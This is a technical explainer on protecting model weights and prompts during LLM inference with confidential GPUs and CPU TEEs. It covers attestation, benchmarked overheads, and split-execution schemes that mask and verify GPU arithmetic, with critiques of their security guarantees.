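A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects a model's weights in the main processor's memory, but a large model does nearly all its arithmetic on GPUs. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read a GPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the main processor. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing blocks that access and encrypts data crossing PCIe. Existing programs run on it unchanged, but some run much more slowly. Researchers have measured throughput losses from under 1% to 88% when serving language models. Much of that variation comes from the software around the model.

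### How a GPU joins the protected domain

NVIDIA has published few details of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how an H100 starts up from NVIDIA's open-source driver, its patents and the messages they intercepted. The sequence is roughly this:

1. Check the firmware. A small processor on the GPU starts first and verifies NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that will run the rest of the chip. The GPU also hashes this firmware for later attestation.
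2. Agree on keys. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the CVM, sets up a shared secret with the GPU. The two sides derive 44 keys from it, so that different channels and directions have different keys.
3. Shut out the host. The GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory and to most of its control registers. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), it also locks its debugging interface and its performance counters, which could leak information about the data.
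4. Attest. Software in the CVM checks the GPU's signed report, which has up to 64 measurements. The signing key depends partly on the firmware's hash, so altered firmware would produce a different key.
5. Start work. If everything matches, the CVM can mark the GPU as ready.

The GPU still can't read the CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts each prompt and puts it in a "bounce buffer", memory that the host can also see. The GPU copies the encrypted prompt from there and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Each side counts the transfers and includes the count in the encryption, so decryption fails if the host replays an old message.

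Gu and colleagues tested the third step by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% in ordinary mode to 0.02% in confidential mode, which still leaves 1,042 readable fields. NVIDIA hasn't documented what all of them do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

### Why the two sets of evidence must be tied together

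A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode, but not which virtual machine is using it. The host assigns GPUs to virtual machines and can reassign them. If a key service checks the processor's quote and the GPU's report separately, the administrator could send it a quote from the approved CVM and a report from a protected GPU in another server, while the CVM is attached to an ordinary GPU. Both signatures would be valid, and the weights could end up in memory that the administrator can read.

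One solution is to make the approved program check the GPU, as Meta's virtual machines do during start-up. The processor's measurement covers the checking code, so a phone that accepts the virtual machine's measurement also verifies that the virtual machine will refuse an unapproved GPU. Patidar and colleagues instead put the GPU's evidence into the processor's quote. Schambach and colleagues send both reports to one service, which provides secrets only after accepting both.

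All three arrangements fail if someone can forge the processor's quote, as Chuang and colleagues did.

### What stays exposed on Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, do not encrypt their memory. That memory sits inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker can't simply slide an interposer under it, as they could with a server's memory modules. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package because such attacks are difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

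The connections between GPUs are easier to reach. Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. In Hopper's mode for eight GPUs, NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, although attestation covers the GPUs and the four switches between them. Meta acknowledges that someone could intercept user data on NVLink, and relies partly on the link's speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. People made much the same argument about server memory before the price of an interposer fell to $159.

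The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink, which according to NVIDIA lets the B200 and B300 support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. It is less clear whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it does, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test. A model owner whose threat model includes attacks on the GPU package should ask NVIDIA whether the memory is encrypted.

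Some information also leaks through the bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its management commands but leaves the queue headers readable. The host can therefore see when commands pass, and it might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the pointers in those headers. These commands manage the GPU's resources and don't carry the model's arithmetic, so it's unclear whether tampering with them would let a host skip the filter. The researchers couldn't confirm how NVIDIA protects the weights and prompts, because that part of the software is closed source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

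NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA says the rack's chips are in full production and that confidential computing now covers the full rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, including all of NVLink. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the full rack, which is too vague to use in planning a budget. NVIDIA also makes the rack's main processors, so customers would presumably rely on one company to vouch for both kinds of chip. Today they need Intel or AMD to vouch for the main processors and NVIDIA to vouch for the GPUs.

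### A paired test on eight B200 GPUs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each workload twice on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s, once with the GPU's confidential mode and TDX on and once with both off. Everything else, including the disks and model files, stayed the same. The researchers restarted the server between runs because leftovers from an earlier job could distort the result. One early test without a restart showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that really loses 2%.

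Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which stands to gain if customers believe protection adds little overhead. Their headline figures come from well-configured systems, but they also published the unfavorable results.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, patched software | 1 | Under 1% of throughput |
| Serving, stock software | 1 | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Serving a large model, long answers | 4 | About 1.5% of throughput |
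| Serving a large model, long answers | 8 | About 3% of throughput |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 10 to 13% more time |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time |

The large model was MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token. It handled 32 requests at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. The researchers ran this test five times with protection and five times without. On eight GPUs they did so in two sessions, in which protection caused losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

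Most of the other serving figures come from single runs, which are much noisier. Two single runs of this eight-GPU test gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. A difference of a percentage point or two elsewhere in the results therefore doesn't mean much, but the gap between 3% and 35% is clearly too large to be noise.

The model owner in the example could offset a 3% loss with about 3% more GPU time. A 30-day training run that took 13% longer would last about 34 days. The 24% figure for 8-bit training is outside the paper's headline range, and Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit training on protected GPUs.

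Protection barely slowed the GPU's arithmetic. It took up 700 MB of the B200's 183 GB of memory and didn't increase power use. Protection slows the workload when commands and data move between chips.

### The price of each submission

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes one decode step. During a step, the main processor submits a series of small programs, called kernels, to the GPU. Protection raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, because each submission has to pass through an encrypted command channel.

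Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a decode step with about 181 submissions, for a batch of eight requests. The expected extra time per step is:

181 × 12 microseconds = 2,172 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds

The multiplication predicts that the step will take about 4.8 milliseconds with protection, up from 2.6 without it. The measured time was 6.4 milliseconds, so protection added closer to 20 microseconds per submission. The researchers describe 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured about 31 on a machine with all eight GPUs in use. The multiplication is a useful rough guide, but here it accounts for only about 60% of the added time.

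A CUDA graph reduces this slowdown by letting the program record the whole series of kernels once, then submit the recording as a single unit at every step. With the full step in one graph, protection increased the time from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, a slowdown of 1.04 times, down from 2.41 times.

Real serving software rarely achieves this fully. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, splits its graph at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones), which leaves about 185 submissions per step. In a test with a nine-billion-parameter model, protection cut throughput by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step took 2.3 milliseconds longer, close to the 2.2 milliseconds that 185 submissions would add at 12 microseconds each. The added time is the same however many requests share the step, and the researchers estimate that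 the throughput loss would shrink to about 15% at the larger batches typical of a busy service.

### When the GPU has to wait for a copy

The losses of 34 to 39% have a different cause. After each step, the serving software copies the new token back to the main processor. Normally the GPU starts its next step during this copy. In confidential mode the copy goes through the bounce buffer, and the software has to wait for it to finish before continuing.

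Asad and Grunseid saw this on SGLang, another open-source serving program, with an eight-billion-parameter model. At 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. It also used less power, because it was idle more often.

Moving the copy to a separate thread lets the GPU keep working. With this and a few smaller patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost at most 0.6% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. In ten further tests with different prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. As of June 2026, the standard releases of these serving programs did not yet include the change. A model owner should therefore ask a provider which software version it runs before accepting an estimate of either 1% or 35%.

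### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

Software can't remove the slowdown caused by encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18% and made small writes take about four times as long. They report a loss of about 10% for operations that combine results from several GPUs, but their figures for the most common one imply 16% (185 GB per second without encryption and 156 with it).

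How much of this a customer notices depends on how the GPUs share the work. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, so the GPUs must combine their results at each layer. In expert parallelism, each GPU holds different parts of the model and receives only the tokens that need those parts, which creates less traffic of this kind. In one pair of tests with short answers, the loss under tensor parallelism grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as the prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The loss for a different model, which avoided tensor parallelism in its attention layers, fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

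Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the overhead of protection. MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94% as many tokens on four GPUs as on eight, with half the overhead.

The loss is also smaller for longer answers, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while they read the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. With eight GPUs and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 7.0% for answers of 1,024, compared with about 3% for the 2,048-token answers in the headline test. Many chat replies and summaries are closer to 256 tokens than to 2,048, so the 3% figure is too low for a service that mostly produces those.

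The filter in the example is an extreme case because it reads the whole prompt and outputs a one-word verdict. The model owner would benefit from running it on a single GPU, where it creates no NVLink traffic.

### Models that don't fit in GPU memory

Encrypted transfers over PCIe are slow because one processor core handles the encryption for each GPU. On the B200 server, large transfers ran at about 10 GB per second, and adding more threads didn't help. Another test in the same paper gives 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 without, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the weights stay on the GPU, the delay matters only at start-up. A 14 GB model would take between 1.4 and 4 seconds to load, instead of about 0.3.

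The slower PCIe transfer matters much more if the model is too big for the GPU's memory. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested a 66-billion-parameter model, which takes up 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB. At least 52 GB of weights then have to cross PCIe every time the model goes through all its layers. This takes 0.8 seconds at the unprotected speed of about 64 GB per second, but almost 9 seconds at the protected speed of about 6 GB per second. The measured throughput fell by up to 88.2%, roughly the drop expected from these speeds.

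A model that fits in the GPU's memory can run into the same problem. Serving software stores intermediate results for each conversation in a cache, and when many users are active, it moves some of that cache to the main processor's memory. In Tan and colleagues' test of a 30-billion-parameter model, protection made little difference when few requests arrived but cut serving capacity by up to 52.8% under heavy load.

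Serving software moves data in a predictable order, for example one layer after another, so PipeLLM can encrypt data before the GPU needs it. A wrong prediction causes a problem because transfers are counted to prevent replay. If PipeLLM has encrypted layers 5, 6 and 7 for transfers 41, 42 and 43, and the software then requests layer 7 first, the GPU would reject that data because the next transfer must be number 41. PipeLLM can often avoid encrypting everything again by sending two empty transfers to bring the count up to 43, or by reordering some requests.

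PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 19.6% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters, without changes to the serving software or hardware. A 20% loss is still large compared with the B200 results. Where the budget allows, renting enough GPU memory to hold the whole model is better, and Asad and Grunseid also advise against moving weights or caches back and forth in confidential mode.

### Running the model without a GPU

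A small model can also run entirely on a protected CPU, which avoids the GPU's extra firmware and encrypted link. Chrapek and colleagues compared Intel SGX, Intel TDX and a confidential H100 using Meta's Llama 2 models. Intel provided hardware and some of the funding for the study.

| | SGX | TDX | Confidential H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead on one processor or GPU | 4.8 to 6.2% | 5.5 to 10.7% | 4.4 to 7.5% |
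| Overhead on two processors | Up to 230% | 12 to 24% | Not applicable |
| Main causes | Memory encryption, leaving the enclave | Memory encryption, virtualisation | PCIe transfers, starting kernels |

SGX performed slightly better than TDX on one processor because it doesn't need a virtual machine. On two processors it performed far worse, because its software couldn't place data in the memory nearest to the processor using it.

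Across their main tests on the processors, Chrapek and colleagues report that throughput fell by less than 10% and latency (here, the wait for each new token) rose by less than 20%. On one processor, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters took well under 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly reading speed. The 70-billion-parameter model needed two processors and was slower than that.

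The H100 was much faster but cost more to rent. For the seven-billion-parameter model, a million tokens cost up to twice as much on the confidential H100 as on a TDX processor with one request at a time, and about the same with 128 simultaneous requests. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. These calculations use 2025 rental prices, including discounted rates for spare processor capacity, so the break-even point has probably moved. The pattern should hold for a small filter with little traffic, which could run on the main processor and leave the GPU to the large model.

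The H100 result looks inconsistent with the findings of Schambach and colleagues, who measured losses of 35.0 to 62.8% on the newer H200. They served an eight-billion-parameter model with NVIDIA's own software, and the loss was smallest with the largest batches. They attribute the losses to the bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid's work suggests a fuller explanation, since waiting for copies can produce losses of this size on an unpatched system. Nobody has run both setups on the same machine, so this is only a plausible guess. NVIDIA's claim that protected inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal speed is consistent with the best B200 results, but it is of little use for predicting the speed of an ordinary installation.

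### Start-up, attestation and traffic between servers

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long a protected virtual machine takes to start or to attest. Schambach and colleagues found that collecting and checking the attestation evidence from a TDX virtual machine and an H200 took 1.16 seconds on average. Their verifier ran on the same server with Intel's certificates already stored, and it skipped some checks that their pre-production hardware didn't support. A distant verifier would take longer. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for days, but it could matter for a service that starts a new virtual machine for each burst of requests.

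The slowdown is larger for models or services that span several servers. Normally a network card can read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite 3 GB per second for this route on cloud machines, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. The traffic also needs separate encryption on the network, which can slow it further.

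Large providers often use one group of servers to process prompts and another to generate answers, and must move each conversation's cache between the two. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder in confidential mode but did not test it. Their training results come from a single server too, so they don't show how much protection would slow a training run on thousands of GPUs.

A newer standard called TDISP could remove much of this detour. It lets a CVM accept a GPU or network card into its protected domain, so the device can read and write the CVM's memory directly over an encrypted link. The processor, GPU and network card would all have to support TDISP. As of June 2026, the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet available on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

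## Keeping the secrets inside and sending masked arithmetic to an ordinary GPU

Split execution works with any GPU, including old or consumer cards that lack confidential computing. A TEE on the main processor holds the secrets and does the light steps of running a model, while the GPU does the heavy multiplications. The program in the TEE masks the numbers before sending them to the GPU and can check the results that come back.

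The basic method does not protect the weights of the model owner in the example. The GPU multiplies by the weights, so it needs them in readable form, and an administrator can copy them. The method can protect the prompts or the correctness of the results, so it suits a company that runs its own model for customers who distrust it, or anyone running a model whose weights are public.

### How a mask hides a multiplication

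Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a vector x, a list of numbers derived from the user's input, by a fixed matrix W of weights. This operation is linear, which means that W(x + r) = Wx + Wr for any other vector r. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, built a system on this equation:

1. Before any request arrives, the TEE picks a random vector r, called the mask, and computes and stores Wr.
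2. When a request produces x, the TEE sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + r).
4. The TEE subtracts the stored Wr, which leaves Wx, and never uses that mask again.

All of this arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, so every value of x + r is equally likely whatever x is. With ordinary addition, a large x would tend to give a large x + r, and the host would learn something about x from the total. Using remainders requires Slalom to convert weights and inputs to whole numbers first.

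Here is the procedure with p = 101, x = (3, 5), r = (60, 98) and a matrix W with rows (2, 7) and (4, 1).

| Step | Where | Calculation | Remainder modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare Wr | TEE, in advance | (806, 338) | (99, 35) |
| Mask the input | TEE | (3 + 60, 5 + 98) | (63, 2) |
| Multiply by W | GPU | (140, 254) | (39, 52) |
| Remove the mask | TEE | (39 − 99, 52 − 35) | (41, 17) |

Multiplying W by x directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41 and 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17. The host sees only (63, 2) and (39, 52). For every possible x there is exactly one mask that would have produced (63, 2), and all masks were equally likely, so the host learns nothing about x. (A real TEE stretches a short secret seed into masks, so the secrecy also depends on the generator that does the stretching.)

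### Checking what the GPU returns

A dishonest administrator could still make the GPU return wrong numbers. If the serving program's filter runs this way, a suitable error might turn its verdict from "flagged" to "pass". Slalom catches such errors with a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The TEE picks a secret random vector s and checks whether the claimed result y satisfies

s · y = (sW) · x

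If s = (5, 9) in the example, then sW = (46, 44). The left side is 5 × 41 + 9 × 17 = 358, and the right side is 46 × 3 + 44 × 5 = 358. Both leave the remainder 55.

Suppose the GPU returns (40, 52) instead of (39, 52). The TEE removes the mask and gets (42, 17), the left side becomes 60, and the TEE rejects the result. Some wrong answers pass, such as (50, 12), which also gives 55, but finding one deliberately requires knowing s. An error (e₁, e₂) passes only if s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ is a multiple of 101. If e₂ is not zero, exactly one of the 101 possible values of s₂ satisfies this for each value of s₁. If e₁ is not zero, the same argument works with the roles reversed. The chance of missing an error is therefore 1/p, or 1 in 101 here.

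When the test is repeated with a new s, the chance that a wrong result passes every time is the product of the chances for each test. Slalom uses p = 2²⁴ − 3, draws each number in s from about a million values and tests every layer twice. The chance that a wrong result from the GPU goes undetected in a 50-layer network is then less than 1 in 22 billion.

The check also takes little computation, because sW doesn't depend on the user's input and the TEE can compute it once and reuse it. Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same secret s for n checks raises the chance of a missed error by at most a factor of n. With sW stored, each check takes one multiplication for every number in x and every number in y. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 16.8 million multiplications to compute but only 8,192 to check.

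### Preparing the masks takes as much work as running the model

The TEE, however, can use each stored Wr only once. If it sent two inputs under the same mask, the host could subtract one message from the other and get the difference between the inputs. Each new mask needs a new Wr, which takes exactly as many multiplications to compute as the layer itself, so precomputation moves the work earlier without reducing it. The TEE can't hand this work to the GPU, because a host that saw r could remove the mask.

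A model with the layout of the eight-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers, and the vectors inside each layer are 4,096, 1,024 or 14,336 numbers long. The matrices in those layers require about 7 billion multiplications per token. To hide one token from the GPU, the TEE must therefore do another 7 billion multiplications on the main processor beforehand. Checking the GPU's results for one token takes about 2.2 million, roughly 3,000 times fewer. This difference is easy to miss in papers that report only the time a request takes once the masks are ready.

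The arrangement makes sense if requests come in bursts, which is the case Tramèr and Boneh have in mind. The TEE can fill its store at night and empty it in the morning. A server that is busy all day has no such slack, and in the long run it can't answer faster than the TEE prepares masks. (The TEE can at least prepare many at once, which uses the processor better than generating one token at a time.)

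The store is also large. Slalom regenerates each r from its seed, but it has to keep every Wr, encrypted, in memory or on a disk outside the TEE. In the Llama layout, these corrections come to 43,008 numbers per layer, or 5.5 MB per token across all layers at four bytes per number. An exchange of 1,000 tokens would use up 5.5 GB of corrections.

### What has to stay inside, and what has to travel

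The TEE can remove an additive mask by subtraction only if the GPU's operation is linear. For example, if the secret 3 is masked by adding 60, squaring the result and subtracting 60² gives 369 instead of 9. The TEE therefore does the nonlinear steps itself, such as the activation functions between layers. In Slalom, this added little work for the TEE, because those steps made up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, one of the image-recognition networks it ran.

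Language models add a harder step. Attention involves multiplying two matrices, Q and K, that both come from the user's text. With a mask on each, the GPU would compute

(Q + A)(K + B)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QBᵀ + AKᵀ + ABᵀ

The TEE can compute ABᵀ in advance. But QBᵀ and AKᵀ depend on the user's text, so the TEE can't compute them until the request arrives, and each takes as much arithmetic as QKᵀ. Unless the designer finds another method, the TEE might as well compute attention itself.

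Every switch between the linear and nonlinear steps sends data across the boundary. In the Llama layout, one token causes this traffic in each layer:

| Round trip | Numbers sent to the GPU | Numbers returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values for attention | 4,096 | 4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Output of attention | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| First half of the feed-forward step | 4,096 | 14,336 + 14,336 | 32,768 |
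| Second half of the feed-forward step | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| All four | 26,624 | 43,008 | 69,632 |

Over 32 layers, that is 2.2 million numbers per token, or about 8.9 MB at four bytes each, in 128 round trips. The final step, which scores every word in the vocabulary, would add some more. A prompt of 1,000 tokens moves 8.9 GB, but its tokens can be sent together, so it still needs only 128 round trips. When the model generates its answer one token at a time, the round-trip delay matters more than the amount of data. If each round trip took 50 microseconds (an assumption, since the delay depends on the machine), the round trips would add 6.4 milliseconds to every token.

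### Slalom's results and why they don't carry over

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor with SGX and one GPU, using image-recognition networks. Throughput was 6 to 20 times that of running a network entirely in the enclave with checking alone, and 4 to 11 times with masking as well. Converting the networks to whole numbers reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

These figures are mainly of historical interest. The enclave ran on a single thread with 128 MB of protected memory, and VGG16 takes up about 500 MB, so the baseline spent much of its time swapping data in and out. The figures with masking also exclude the time spent preparing the masks. The same GPU without protection was more than 50 times faster than the enclave, so Slalom recovered only part of the lost speed.

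### Policies that need only correct results

Masking adds much more overhead than checking, so a TEE can skip it when a policy doesn't require secrecy. Suppose a company runs a public model on rented machines, its prompts aren't confidential, and its policy requires a particular filter to examine each one. The company needs to know that the filter's arithmetic was right, but it doesn't matter if the host reads the prompts, so the TEE can send the GPU unmasked data and only check the results.

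Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take this route with VeriAttn, a system described in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*. They first measured how a language model performs when it follows Slalom's pattern, with matrix products on the GPU and everything else in the TEE. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, a single attention head (one of many that work in parallel) produces a table of 36 million scores. The GPU had to send those scores to the TEE, which turned them into weights and sent them back. For long prompts, this traffic and the TEE's computation took up much of the time.

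VeriAttn runs the whole attention calculation on the GPU, including the exponentials that turn scores into weights, and uses the TEE only to check it. Slalom's version of Freivalds' test needs exact whole numbers, but attention produces rounded values, so Chen and colleagues devised new checks for the matrix products and the exponentials. They also overlap copying, computing and checking so that neither processor sits idle.

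They tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a TDX machine.

| | Slalom's pattern | Everything inside TDX |
|---|---|---|
| VeriAttn's speedup, time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60 to 3.38 times | 3.14 to 5.19 times |
| VeriAttn's speedup, time per token, 10,000-token answer | 3.86 to 5.42 times | 2.21 to 3.15 times |

In the second row, VeriAttn's smallest gain over Slalom's pattern is larger than its largest gain over plain TDX, so for long answers Slalom's pattern was slower than not using the GPU at all. Once the conversation's cache outgrows the GPU's memory, the overflow has to cross the boundary repeatedly. Processing the cache also depends mostly on reading memory, and the GPU in the paper's comparison reads memory only about eight times as fast as a server processor, though it can do over 100 times as much arithmetic per second. VeriAttn therefore lets the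 TEE process part of the cache where it is already stored.

### TwinShield and Talaria hide the prompts

If the prompts are confidential, the designer has to handle attention another way. In *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEEs and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe TwinShield, a system that sends the attention computation to the GPU in masked form. It aims to hide both the weights and the prompts, and it checks the results. Xue and colleagues report that about 87% of the computation runs on GPUs, at 4.0 to 6.1 times the speed of earlier approaches.

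For the linear layers, TwinShield uses the same kind of mask as Slalom. For attention, it multiplies the numbers by secret factors and shuffles their order, which gives much weaker protection. A random mask modulo p makes every input equally likely, but scaled and shuffled numbers keep some of their original structure. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) call this part of the design ad hoc and open to algebraic attacks, and note that it has no security proof. They have a competing system to promote, but the missing proof is a fair objection.

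*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, a system for a cloud company that won't show its weights to the customer and a customer who won't show prompts or answers to the company. The weights stay on the company's GPU, while attention and all other steps that need no weights run in a confidential virtual machine that the customer controls. The company also attests that virtual machine, because a customer who could read the intermediate results inside it could calculate the weights.

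In this arrangement, the TEE doesn't have W, so it can't compute the correction Wr itself. In Talaria, the TEE generates a small set of vectors and sends them to the GPU, which multiplies each by W once. Each later mask r is a secret random combination of those vectors, and the TEE gets Wr by combining the GPU's results in the same way. This also removes most of the preparation that Slalom requires.

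The shortcut appears to leak information. Suppose the set contains one vector, (1, 2), so that every mask is a multiple of it. The TEE hides x = (3, 5) by adding ten times that vector and sends (13, 25). The host doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which gives 2 × 13 − 25 = 1. This equals 2 × 3 − 5, so the host has learned a fact about x without knowing the mask. If the inputs have d numbers and the set has m vectors, the host learns at least d − m such combinations, and Talaria requires m to be smaller than d. The construction in the main text seems to confine masks in this way, although Huang and colleagues warn against doing so in their appendix.

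Talaria's measurements probably make its masking look far more secure than it is. On unprotected data, the best of three published attacks recovered over 97.5% of the tokens in users' prompts. Talaria cut that to 1.34% on average, and its answers were identical to those of the unprotected model. But none of the three attacks, as the paper describes them, tries to cancel the mask first, which an attacker who knows the design would try immediately.

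### What the noise in SpliTEE guarantees

SpliTEE hides prompts with a different kind of mask, designed to avoid converting values to whole numbers, which can damage the model's output. In SpliTEE's test of Slalom's masking, adapted to a three-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit numbers, none of 100 answers matched the original word for word, although most kept roughly the same meaning.

SpliTEE therefore keeps the model's ordinary decimal numbers and adds random noise drawn from a bell curve. The TEE later subtracts the noise multiplied by W, as in Slalom. The noise can't be too large, because rounding destroys more detail as the noise grows. With seven digits of precision, 0.1234567 + 10,000 becomes 10,000.12, and subtracting 10,000 leaves only 0.12. The second half of the feed-forward step needed so much noise that the answers were ruined, so Batan Arachchige and colleagues kept that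 half inside the TEE. In the eight-billion-parameter layout above, it would account for 27% of the multiplications.

With the masks prepared in advance, SpliTEE ran nearly twice as fast as inference wholly inside TDX. For an 800-token answer from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the time from almost 83 seconds to at most 36. But the protected Llama model still took, on average, 8.4 times as long as it did on the GPU alone. Confidential GPUs often lose only a few percent of their speed, so a customer who can rent one has little reason to choose SpliTEE for speed.

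The experiments show that some kind of mask is necessary. The researchers trained a language model to rebuild prompts from the numbers the GPU receives in the first layer. Without masks, its reconstructions were about 80% similar in meaning to the originals and shared about 70% of their tokens. When GPT-5.4 cleaned up the reconstructions, the similarity rose to almost 90%. With SpliTEE's noise, similarity fell to about 5%, and the reconstructions shared fewer tokens with the real prompts than two unrelated prompts share with each other.

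The formal guarantee is much weaker than those results. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn about a single item, in this case one token. The noise has a standard deviation of Δ/ε, where Δ is an upper limit on how far the vector can move when one token replaces another. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, an attacker who sees one noisy vector and has to choose between two equally likely tokens can be right at most about 69% of the time.

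But the GPU sees far more than one vector. SpliTEE sends data out at three points in each of the Llama model's 28 layers, so a single token produces at least 84 noisy vectors. Under the rule for combining such guarantees, the effective ε grows with the square root of that number:

√84 × 1 ≈ 9.2

At that level, the guarantee allows an attacker to pick the right token more than 99.99% of the time, so it hardly limits the attacker. Counting the later tokens, whose vectors also depend on this one, would weaken the guarantee further. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that their stated guarantee leaves out the repeated transfers, and write that counting them all would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

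So the case for SpliTEE depends on the attack's failure. That failure is some evidence of security, because Δ is a worst case that real prompts don't come near. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 and succeeded only at ε = 2,500. But the attacker trained on just 1,800 prompts and combined data only from different points within one layer, so someone who combined data from all 28 layers might do better. Masks modulo p are the better choice for a customer with valuable prompts, because their secrecy doesn't weaken with use as long as every mask is new.

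Another limitation of SpliTEE and Talaria is that both assume an "honest but curious" host, which reads everything it can but carries out the arithmetic correctly. Neither checks the GPU's results, so although they could protect users' prompts from a company that tries to read them, they could not enforce the filter rule against an administrator willing to change the filter's numbers.

### Maverick puts the user's computer in the trusted role

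The trusted side of the split can be the user's own laptop instead of a TEE, as in *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026). The laptop does the nonlinear steps, and an untrusted remote server multiplies by the weights of a public model. The user then needs no attestation and doesn't have to rely on a chip maker.

Both of Slalom's preparations are hard to do on a laptop because each requires work with the full weight matrices. Maverick replaces these preparations with tables that anyone can compute from the public weights and all users can share. To check the GPU's results, it uses an error-correcting code to spread any error across many positions, so the laptop will very likely find the error by testing a few positions at random.

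For secrecy, the laptop makes each mask by combining a few vectors that it picks secretly from a large public set. The correction combines the matching columns of a ready-made table, so it takes little work. This resembles Talaria's shortcut, but here the masks look random across the whole space, so the trick of cancelling them fails. The security depends on an assumption called learning parity with noise, which is roughly that nobody can efficiently work out which few vectors were combined, or even tell the mask from random numbers.

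In the mode that only checks results, the server sees the prompt, runs the whole model and streams its intermediate results to the user's computer, which repeats the nonlinear steps and verifies the rest. Each request needs one round trip. Merbaum and colleagues tested a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a 16 GB one. Both generated text from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 81 to 270 times faster than they could alone, but the baseline was very slow because the model didn't fit in either machine's memory. The laptop alone needed almost an hour for 128 tokens. The results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, are more informative. Neither machine could run it alone, but with the server the laptop produced 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33.

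Hiding the prompt is less practical over the internet because it requires a round trip for every multiplication. Merbaum and colleagues suggest using this mode inside a data centre, where a GPU in a TEE could pass most of its work to unprotected GPUs nearby. In their test on a 72-billion-parameter model, with a fast link between the GPUs, Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC, a similar system that also hides the weights but doesn't check results. The comparison includes the time spent preparing masks for MOSAIC but not for Maverick.

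Maverick also works with whole numbers but adjusts the conversion to suit each model. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% for the Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4. The poor answers in SpliTEE's test of Slalom therefore probably came from a crude 8-bit conversion rather than from masking modulo p.

| System | Hides prompts from the host? | Catches wrong results? | Where does attention run? |
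|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Yes | Yes | Not applicable, image networks only |
| TwinShield | Yes, without a proof for attention | Yes | GPU, in disguise |
| VeriAttn | No | Yes | Mostly GPU |
| Talaria | Doubtful | No | TEE |
| SpliTEE | Against the attacks tested | No | TEE |
| Maverick, checking only | No | Yes | Server, repeated by the user's computer |
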